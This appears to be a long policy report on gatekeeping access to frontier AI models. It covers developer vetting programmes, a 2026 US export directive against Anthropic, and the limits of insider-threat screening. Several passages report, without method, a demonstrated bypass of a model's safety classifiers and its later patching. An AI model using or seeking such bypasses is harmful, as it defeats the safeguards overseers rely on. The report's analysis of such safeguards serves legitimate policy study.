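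Approved OpenAI customers may use Daybreak only for their own internal security work, and buying a subscription does not guarantee access. The contract allows OpenAI to suspend a customer in its "sole discretion" and without a refund. A customer that gives false information on the form, or fails to report a change, has breached the contract. OpenAI therefore has a remedy if it catches a customer lying, but the threat of a breach claim is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service.

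### The biology programmes

One of OpenAI's two routes to its biology capabilities gives organisations its mainline models for legitimate life-science work. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires that the research fit the institution's mission, and that the institution have channels for reporting misconduct and a named person in charge of monitoring insider threats. The institution also needs basic controls on insider risk, including regular reviews of access and background checks "where appropriate", and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These conditions concern how a laboratory supervises its people, which an identity check cannot establish.

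The other route leads to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life-science research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. The Discovery tier is for everyday scientific work and has stricter monitoring. The Research tier is for frontier biology and has the newest model, and access to it requires further review. In September OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). But the plan for academic laboratories, which includes free seats, is open only to US universities. A laboratory in Kenya or Brazil has to apply through an institution with a business agreement.

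Anthropic has been slower to widen access for biologists. In August 2026 it offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, but those in biology and chemistry could use only its Opus-class models. At the time, it was setting up an access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. It has since introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life-science professionals looser biology safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet. Approval for cyber work does not carry over to biology, so a vetted penetration tester who asks about a biological virus is subject to the same biology safeguards as before.

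OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. The rules and announcements above include no equivalent of the CyScenarioBench comparison for either company's biology scheme, so it is harder to judge how much friction safeguards create in biology than in cyber.

### Criteria, reasons and appeals

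Anthropic is the more specific of the two about the evidence it wants for cyber work. A testing firm can read the conditions for the Red Team tier and get a rough idea of whether it would qualify, though Anthropic warns that meeting them does not guarantee approval. Anthropic is less specific about what counts against an applicant.

The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed five considerations: the nature of the work, whether Anthropic could verify the organisation, the environment in which it operated, whom the work was for, and the tier it wanted. "Environment" included local law and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly served military, intelligence or police customers. The current rules omit this list. If Anthropic still weighs these factors, a firm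 in a country it considers risky can meet every published condition, be refused, and never learn why.

Anthropic has also removed the appeal route. In July, its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* acknowledged that Anthropic would sometimes wrongly decline eligible applicants and offered an appeal form. Refused applicants may now reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. The wait is short, and reapplying probably works well for someone who forgot a certificate. It is not much use to an applicant who does not know what was wrong, because Anthropic promises a decision or a request for more information, but not reasons.

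OpenAI explains less when an individual fails its checks. Its support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. Some applicants may try again if the system offers another attempt. In some regions, OpenAI's current requirements prevent it from approving an account for Daybreak, no matter how strong the applicant's record is.

OpenAI has made one known error of this kind. It found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected Blue users, then apologised and invited them to reapply. It told them that it would judge new applications under its current requirements and could not guarantee to restore access.

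OpenAI tells GPT-Rosalind applicants to follow the decision notice or contact support. This lets them ask questions but doesn't give them a right to have someone else review the decision. OpenAI's terms for its mainline biology scheme, like those for its cyber scheme, give it wide discretion to suspend access.

Both companies have a serious reason to keep some checks secret. An attacker who learns that an application failed because of a newly registered web address will use an older one next time. But silence hurts honest researchers more than criminals, because a criminal group can submit several false identities and learn from which ones succeed, while a researcher has only one identity and must guess what to correct. Giving a broad reason, such as "we could not confirm your employer", would help the researcher a good deal and reveal little that criminals could not discover by trying.

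### Outside evaluators

Some outsiders need access to test the models. SecurityBrief UK reported that OpenAI gave two government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. Both bodies had already tested early versions of Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic says they found a range of vulnerabilities, which helped it strengthen the classifiers.

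Private evaluators have recently gained deeper access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

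This access depends on an agreement with the developer, so a capable critic whom neither company wants to work with may be unable to get it. An evaluator who has access can attack a classifier and count how often it fails, but to find out whether a developer approves the right people, the evaluator would need a sample of accepted and refused applications and some knowledge of what the accepted users later did.

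### What a refusal achieves

The best evidence for selective access comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026 with about 50 partners. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the aim was to give the defenders of important software time to repair flaws before attackers had similar models. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop. Between April and July the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws were of high or critical severity.

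These numbers show that defenders gained a great deal from access. They do not by themselves show that refusing others helped anyone, because a general release might have let other defenders find still more. The case for refusal depends on what attackers would have done with the same models, and OpenAI's results with GPT-6 Cyber are better evidence of that. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported that the model helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and that 588 of those vulnerabilities were previously unknown. A criminal group that obtained these exploits first would have had hundreds of ways into machines whose owners had no fix to install.

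Refusing someone access to a closed model stops them only until a comparable open-weight model is released, because anyone can download and run an open-weight model without approval. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the leading closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If that gap applied to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which reached its first users in April, a comparable open-weight model would have arrived in October or November. Refusing an attacker in April would therefore have delayed them by six or seven months, and refusing them in August by only two or three.

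The actual delay could be longer for attackers who lack the hardware or skill to run a large model, and shorter for those who can steal an approved account. Because developers keep releasing better models, an attacker who relies on open weights stays about half a year behind the approved defenders as long as the gap persists, even though each capability eventually reaches open-weight models. This is an advantage if defenders use the half-year to repair vulnerabilities, since any they have verified but not repaired will still be there when the attacker catches up.

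The same arithmetic applies when a developer wrongly refuses a defender. Independent researchers lose most at the second tier. They often have to show that a flaw can be exploited to persuade a software company that it is serious, but Anthropic reserves exploit development for organisations. Small firms can meet the rules, but certificates and paperwork take up a larger share of their time than of a large vendor's. Defenders in countries that a developer considers risky may have no way to get access. Hospitals there use much the same software as American ones, and criminals can attack them with whatever tools they can get.

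A refused researcher may also turn to an open-weight model, where no developer can watch for misuse or offer help. This matters little if the researcher is honest, but a developer that refuses many honest researchers learns less about how they work and which safeguards get in their way.

Subsidies can help defenders who cannot pay, but not those whom the developer will not approve. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security, and OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise public agencies and essential services with limited resources. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* extends its offer to non-profits and open-source maintainers, but does not guarantee that an applicant will get access to a model.

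Developers may be able to help more people by giving them a model's results without access to the model. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot instruct Mythos to write an exploit, so Anthropic considers the risk much lower than with direct access. Vetted security firms can also apply to use Claude on a client's behalf, delivering only finished work that their staff have reviewed. A company can use either arrangement without joining the Cyber Verification Program itself. But Claude Security scans only code that the customer owns, so it is of little use to independent researchers, who mostly look for flaws in other people's code.

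## What happens when a government decides who gets access?

Until June 2026, AI developers decided by themselves who could use their most capable models. That month the US government took over part of that decision. It first invited developers to cooperate. Ten days later it used export law against one of them, and by the end of the month it also had a say in which customers a second company could serve.

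### From invitation to directive

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, after postponing a nearly identical draft in late May, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities pass a certain threshold. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify, using a classified test. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. This part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing, and the order gives a rejected company no rights it can enforce in court.

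On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable beforehand and had approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

Three days later, at 5:21 pm in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Its central demand was that Anthropic apply for a licence before exporting either model anywhere, or transferring it to any "foreign person" wherever located, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). That included foreign employees at Anthropic's own offices. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer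 Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A passport check at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that many companies build a model into their own software, which may automatically pass on a foreign employee's request. Anthropic would therefore have needed its customers to sort their own staff and contractors by nationality too.

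Press reports and Anthropic described the directive as a ban on foreign nationals. The legal term is narrower and does not cover permanent residents, such as Ding and Alfozan.

Mythos became available again before Fable. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex to a second letter, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable remained unavailable even though it had more safeguards, which makes sense if officials trusted the listed organisations more than the filter. Officials had also stopped relying on nationality alone, so a French engineer at a listed electricity company could use Mythos again while an American at an unlisted one could not.

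Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos remained limited to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for other Glasswing members, including those abroad.

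### A request to OpenAI

On the same day as Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model. It released the model to only about 20 customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes the restriction to a government request and describes the customers as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That wording does not make clear who made the final decision on access. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, the administration had approved the customers. OpenAI did not name them.

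OpenAI's announcement mentions no bypass like the one reported for Fable. In the company's tests, Sol found flaws in the browsers Chromium and Firefox but did not build a complete working attack by itself, and OpenAI judged the model below its critical threshold for cyber risk. The restriction was a precaution against what those tests might have missed. OpenAI accepted it as the quickest way to a general release, but objected to such restrictions becoming the long-term default because they keep the best tools from defenders and foreign partners.

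Anthropic had a letter that it could read and a customer could challenge. But a company left off OpenAI's list had no government decision to appeal, because the choice was officially OpenAI's.

### The legal authority

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows Commerce to notify a company privately that it needs a licence for certain transfers because there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. This notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a general rule normally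 requires. Commerce had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

These powers apply to Fable only if using a model counts as an export, which is doubtful. A user types a request and gets an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

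Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible reply from Commerce, that access to a model might eventually give away the technology itself. A rival can put a huge number of questions to the model and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. But ordinary software carries a similar risk. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the export regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make a program controlled technology, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model a transfer of controlled technology.

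Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. He considers weights the easiest thing to control, because they are the technology. But a control on weights alone would hardly affect ordinary users and would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might be needed to repair the flaw. Commerce could also argue that certain answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. That would justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

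The directive was also much broader than the danger it cited. The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the directive covered every foreign person, so a Canadian paralegal needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did. Mayer Brown found no precedent for this.

No court has ruled on any of this, so Commerce can try the same argument again. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and called the harm to its business "existential", as reported in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

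### Reasons and secrecy

Just Security noted at the time that the government had published neither the directive nor its reasons. Outsiders know the wording because reporters obtained the letter. The letter expressed a fear of use by foreign military intelligence but gave no facts showing this was likely. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible bypass.

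In a letter dated 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the Commerce Department 12 questions about the decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked which tests supported it, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to regain access. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for identifying an emerging technology.

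Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, answered part of this at a House hearing in July. He said there had been no interagency review because an "is informed" letter did not require one. He denied that a phone call had prompted the decision and said it rested on the government's own risk evaluation (S&P Global, 2026), which he did not produce.

### Was the directive justified?

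Much of the public case for the directive came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account, a partner trusted by both sides showed a way past Fable's safeguards, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, using export law only after Anthropic refused. Anthropic has since confirmed that researchers at Amazon, its investor and cloud provider, reported the problem.

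This case is stronger than the lack of published evidence might suggest. Fable's safeguards were the main barrier between the public and abilities that Anthropic reserved for selected partners. Officials could not be sure on 12 June whether Amazon's method would unlock one minor task or many dangerous ones, and Anthropic had said that someone would probably find a general bypass eventually. A Chinese state-backed group had already used Claude Code in attacks the year before. A suspension, however damaging, could be reversed, but a hostile intelligence service could have experimented with the method for as long as Fable was online and kept whatever it learned.

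But banning foreign persons was an odd way to address that danger, because a bypass works for anyone who types it and a foreign intelligence service can use an American's account. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, Americans would have kept access to Fable with the reported flaw still open. The complete shutdown protected far better against the bypass, and it happened only because Anthropic could not carry out the directive as written. The directive used nationality as its criterion because export law gave Commerce power over transfers to foreigners, not because anyone had shown that foreigners were the ones misusing Fable.

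The critics' best evidence is that other models could do what Amazon's researchers had done with the bypass. The researchers had used it to find a number of software flaws and, in one case, to get code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws when given the same tasks. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit could produce it, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, so switching off Fable could not have kept that exploit from China.

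Outside experts agreed with Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in this result. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risk beyond those that other public models already posed, and told reporters that "pretty much nobody" in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the directive. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift it.

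Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The centre is part of Commerce, and Kessler had said it is where the department assesses such risks. If Anthropic describes the centre's findings fairly, they are awkward for the government. On the public evidence, Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. But it is harder to rule out that a variation of the method would have given them more, and the government may have had secret evidence of this.

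Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also made Fable flag more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement still inconveniences honest users.

### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

Even a well-founded directive would not settle how a government should make such decisions. Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, addresses this question in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. She accepts that there are good reasons to release powerful models in stages and to vet experts before giving them more access. But she objects to criteria that outsiders cannot see or challenge, especially the classified threshold in the order of 2 June.

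Hurel calls the first result fragmentation. Each developer has its own access tiers, and the government has added another arrangement without a shared definition of "trusted partner" or "preview access". A security researcher approved by one company may have to seek approval again from the next, and outside evaluators have no agreed standard for how much access a proper test requires.

The second is the exclusion of allied users, who lost Fable and Mythos overnight, without warning and without any suspicion against them. Hurel predicts that other countries will respond by building their own models or using Chinese open-weight ones, and mentions that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Some of her examples of regional models, such as Latam-GPT, which Chile's president announced in February, predate the directive, so they cannot be reactions to it.

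Hurel uses "capture" to mean that governments can shape what a company sells when each company has to negotiate alone. A developer that the Pentagon has just designated a supply-chain risk, as it had Anthropic, is in a poor position to refuse a "voluntary" preview. Other developers may be glad to accept, because becoming a trusted government partner could bring contracts and keep competitors out. OpenAI's release fits this worry fairly well, since the company complied with a process it publicly criticised.

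There is a good argument for keeping the threshold secret. Adversaries would learn from a published test what American intelligence looks for, and a developer could train a model to score just below the line. This argument doesn't apply to the rules for choosing partners. Hurel proposes publishing what triggers a review and what a company must do to qualify as trusted. A hospital in Lyon or a small security firm in Ohio could then find out whether it had any chance of qualifying.

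### The European comparison

The European Union also gives officials access to frontier models, but under published rules. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information and documents from a developer, and can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A request for access under Article 92 must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. Lutnick's letter cited its legal basis but gave Anthropic little it could check or rebut.

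RUSI treats this contrast as central, but it has limits. The European articles concern the regulator's own access, so their closest American equivalent is the 30-day preview. They do not cover which companies should get a model early or which foreigners may use it. The rules on access are not fully clear in Europe either, despite the published powers. The EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it, and developers are reluctant to open their models to an office that can also regulate them.

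### From July to December

In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Both statements can be true if officials choose the first users and leave the later public release to the developer.

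The voluntary testing framework that Trump ordered was ready on time at the start of August, Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). The order had classified the test of cyber capabilities but not the framework, so observers expected to read the framework, but the White House showed it only to the companies involved. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

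Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites them as saying that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but defines neither condition clearly. A developer can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days. During that time, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees have limited use of the model. These restrictions should reduce insider risk, but they could also keep the company's safety researchers away from the model just before release.

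The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Chinese developers would not have submitted theirs anyway, but American companies that publish weights fear that customers will prefer models with apparent government approval. Critics with different politics dislike the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually wants fewer rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

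Kessler's testimony supports Thierer's description. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know Commerce has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the route in the June order. Developers can still decline the preview, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic.

Companies hoping to become trusted partners were no better informed by September, when The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. It was also still unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

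Since October the government has also helped judge individual applicants, through joint reviews with Anthropic for Specialized Access. Officials may know things about an applicant that Anthropic cannot find out. But a rejected organisation may never learn whether the objection came from Anthropic or the government.

Congress has not yet decided who should hold these powers. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would create a civilian-led federal framework for overseeing frontier AI. Lori Trahan, one of its House sponsors, argues that a civilian agency can "be seen and questioned" in a way that the national security apparatus cannot. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The act could give the Commerce Department clear authority for much of what the department did to Anthropic on a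 doubtful legal basis.

Without waiting for that bill, Commerce issued a rule on 15 November restricting remote use of advanced AI chips by companies from China and certain other countries. It had earlier advised that the export regulations did not cover selling computing capacity, and had supported the bill as a way to get the power to restrict remote use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule would take effect only on publication in the Federal Register, which had not happened by 18 November. The rule covers chips, not models, but it relies on a similarly broad view of what Commerce may control. If a court accepts that view, a future directive against a model would be easier to defend. The two bills, like S. 5601, will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first.

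## How well can screening detect bad intent?

Companies and governments that decide who gets access have to rely on checks that pass some people who mean harm and flag some who don't. When very few of the people screened mean harm, those flagged wrongly can far outnumber those flagged correctly, even if the check is fairly good.

### The base-rate problem

Imagine a developer with 5,000 employees, five of them disloyal. It screens everyone with a check that flags 80 per cent of disloyal people and 5 per cent of loyal ones. The check flags four of the five disloyal employees and about 250 of the 4,995 loyal ones. So of the roughly 254 employees flagged, four, or 1.6 per cent, are disloyal.

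Bayes' rule gives the general form of this calculation. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of disloyal people whom the check flags, and *f* the share of loyal people whom it flags, then

P(disloyal, given a flag) = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With *b* = 0.001, *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05, the chance that a flagged person is disloyal is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.04995), or about 0.016. This is easily confused with the 80 per cent, which is the share of disloyal people who are flagged. A flag makes disloyalty about 16 times as likely, but from a base rate of only one in 1,000. Even with a base rate of one in 435, the figure implied by Coxon's claim about spies, fewer than 4 per cent of the people flagged would be disloyal.

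Many checks produce a score or a degree of concern, and the employer chooses the threshold at which to act. The table shows how the invented check's results change with the threshold. It assumes that the scores of loyal and disloyal staff follow two bell curves of the same width. The numbers of people are averages.

| Share of loyal staff flagged | Disloyal staff flagged, out of 5 | Loyal staff flagged | Chance that a flagged person is disloyal |
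|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.75 | 999 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 4 | 250 | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 2.3 | 25 | 8.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 5 | 21% |

The developer has to flag a fifth of its workforce to catch nearly all the disloyal employees. If it limits false alarms to five, it misses most of the disloyal employees.

A second check can greatly reduce the number of loyal employees wrongly flagged. Suppose the developer checks the 254 flagged employees again, with the same error rates, and acts only on those who fail both checks. On average, 3.2 disloyal employees and about 12 loyal ones would fail both, so the chance that someone in this group is disloyal rises to 20 per cent. But the developer would now miss an average of 1.8 of the five disloyal employees instead of one.

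This works only if the checks make their mistakes independently. If an interviewer worries about an applicant's relatives abroad and a questionnaire then asks about the same relatives, the second result adds little information. If the second check flagged half of the loyal people who failed the first, instead of 5 per cent, about 125 loyal people would fail both, and the chance that someone who failed both had bad intent would be only 2.5 per cent.

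### The polygraph study

Those error rates are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Martin and Mercer (2025) write in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on insider risk, that many personnel security practices rest on limited empirical evidence. The polygraph, or lie detector, is an exception in that scientists have at least tried to measure its accuracy. It records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying.

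US law bars most private employers from using the polygraph. Before the ban, an estimated 400,000 workers a year suffered adverse consequences after wrongly failing a test, according to Senate testimony cited in Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002). Congress exempted government agencies, which kept using it to look for spies. An AI developer can therefore make little use of the polygraph, but the evidence about it is a useful guide to what mass screening can achieve.

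The main review of that evidence is the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Its estimates come from 57 studies of specific incidents, typically mock crimes. The median accuracy index across 52 sets of laboratory data was 0.86. The index is the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1. The invented check in the 5,000-person example would score about 0.96.

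The committee expected the tests to be less accurate in practice than the studies suggested. Volunteers in a laboratory have little to lose by failing. In field studies, some examiners already knew the evidence against the person they were testing, and researchers often had no independent way to establish who had lied.

Screening is even harder than investigating a known incident because the questions are less specific. After a theft, an examiner can ask whether someone took a particular file home yesterday. In a routine screening, the examiner has to ask something like whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. Two employees who once committed the same minor lapse may disagree about whether that question covers it, and react differently. Only one field study bore directly on the accuracy of tests for job applicants, and the committee considered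 it flawed.

The committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, taking a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the committee thought polygraphs could achieve. It compared a "suspicious" threshold, which many employees would fail, with a "friendly" one, which few would fail.

| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
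| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

At the suspicious threshold, an agency would have to investigate about 200 people for each spy among them. At the friendly threshold, the test gives the right result for more than 99.5 per cent of employees, but a test that passed everybody would be right for 99.9 per cent.

The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees. The Energy Department, whose laboratories had prompted much of the committee's work, later narrowed its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

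The errors may affect some people more than others. The committee found evidence that truthful people may react as examiners expect liars to if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty. A researcher who knows that colleagues suspect her of spying could fail for that reason. A trained spy, however, may be able to pass. IT World Canada reported that even silently counting backwards can change the body's response to a question.

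Convicted spies have given a more favourable account of the polygraph. US intelligence agencies interviewed some of them for a research programme called Project Slammer, and the Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) describes the polygraph as consistently the most effective security measure. The spies saw most other procedures only as inconveniences.

A polygraph can frighten people into confessing, or deter them from spying, without being good at telling lies from truth. The National Research Council accepted that the polygraph probably had some value of this kind, but found no evidence that it produced confessions more readily than an inert machine that the subject believed was a polygraph. It also worried that officials who trusted the test too much would relax other precautions. An AI company could make the same mistake by letting a well-screened custodian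 handle model weights alone.

### When insiders turn

All these calculations assume that disloyal employees are already disloyal when the employer checks them, but often they are not. The spies interviewed for Project Slammer "almost invariably" first thought of espionage after they had reached a position of trust. They said their options had narrowed until spying seemed reasonable. The project's interim report therefore recommended keeping the initial screening but paying more attention to monitoring and repeat checks.

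The UK's National Protective Security Authority advises organisations on insider risk and draws on the country's 2013 Insider Data Collection Study. Its *Personnel Security* (2015) highlights insider acts by employees who had no malicious intent when they joined but whose loyalties changed later. It also lists conditions the employer is responsible for, such as poor management and ineffective grievance procedures.

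In larger collections of American cases, most spies volunteered. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* covers 148 cases from 1945 to 1998, with 87 volunteers, or 62 per cent of those whose route into spying was known. A foreign intelligence service made the first approach in 29 cases, and most of the rest began with family or friends. Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947 – 2015* (2017), a study for the US Defense Department, found a similar share of volunteers, 60 per cent, among the 67 offenders who began after 1989.

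These figures do not directly show when someone became disloyal, since a person could take a job to steal secrets and look for a buyer afterwards. A more serious problem is that they cover only people the authorities caught. By Fischer's count, investigators stopped almost 40 per cent of volunteers before they passed anything on, but only 7 per cent of recruits. Spies with professional help are evidently harder to catch, so recruits probably make up a larger share of spies than the figures suggest. The same may be true of people who join an organisation to spy on it.

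Some people already intend to spy when they apply for a clearance. Herbig recounts how a Cuban intelligence officer recruited Kendall Myers and his wife, Gwendolyn, and told Myers to look for a job in Washington that would give him access to secrets. Myers joined the State Department in 1985, received a Top Secret clearance, and was not arrested until 2009. The couple took no money for spying, so a search for unexplained income would have found nothing.

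An employer therefore needs checks at hiring, but cannot expect them to catch most disloyal staff. Suppose that, of the five disloyal people in the 5,000-person example, one already meant harm when hired and four turned later. A hiring check that catches 80 per cent of those who already mean harm would stop, on average, only 0.8 of the five.

### What continuing checks should look for

Repeating the check every year produces more false alarms. If each annual check wrongly flags 5 per cent of loyal staff, and the errors are independent, 23 per cent of them, or about 1,130 people, will have been flagged at least once after five years. If the errors tend to fall on the same people, fewer will be flagged, but those people will come under suspicion repeatedly.

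Looking for signs of personal trouble has a similar weakness. In Herbig's data, 33 per cent of the 209 offenders reportedly had trouble with debt in the six months before they began offending. Suppose that 10 per cent of loyal employees have similar trouble. Learning that an employee has trouble with debt would then raise the chance of disloyalty from one in 1,000 to about one in 300. The true share of spies with debt trouble may be higher, because Herbig relied on published sources with many gaps, but such trouble would remain weak evidence as long as many loyal people also have it.

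Heuer argues in *The Insider Espionage Threat* that common troubles predict so little because a serious betrayal requires all of an opportunity, a motive, a way of overcoming moral inhibitions or fear, and an event that triggers the decision. Divorce or a lost promotion might be such an event, but most people who go through one respond by adjusting their expectations or working harder. An employer can do most about opportunity, because it can limit what one person can reach without having to predict who will betray it.

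Conduct at work can be much better evidence than personal trouble. Suppose half of all thieves upload confidential files to a private account, as Ding did at Google, but only one in 1,000 loyal employees ever does. Discovering such an upload would raise the chance that an employee is disloyal from one in 1,000 to about one in three. The employee might still be innocent, but the upload would be a far better reason to investigate than debt.

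Continuing checks also depend on people noticing and reporting warning signs. In an experiment described in MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, researchers sent employees three staged messages modelled on real approaches by foreign adversaries, each more obvious than the last. No more than 39 per cent reported them. Project Slammer's subjects said they could easily explain away new wealth or foreign travel because colleagues rarely challenged their stories. So when an employee explains where new money came from, someone has to check the explanation.

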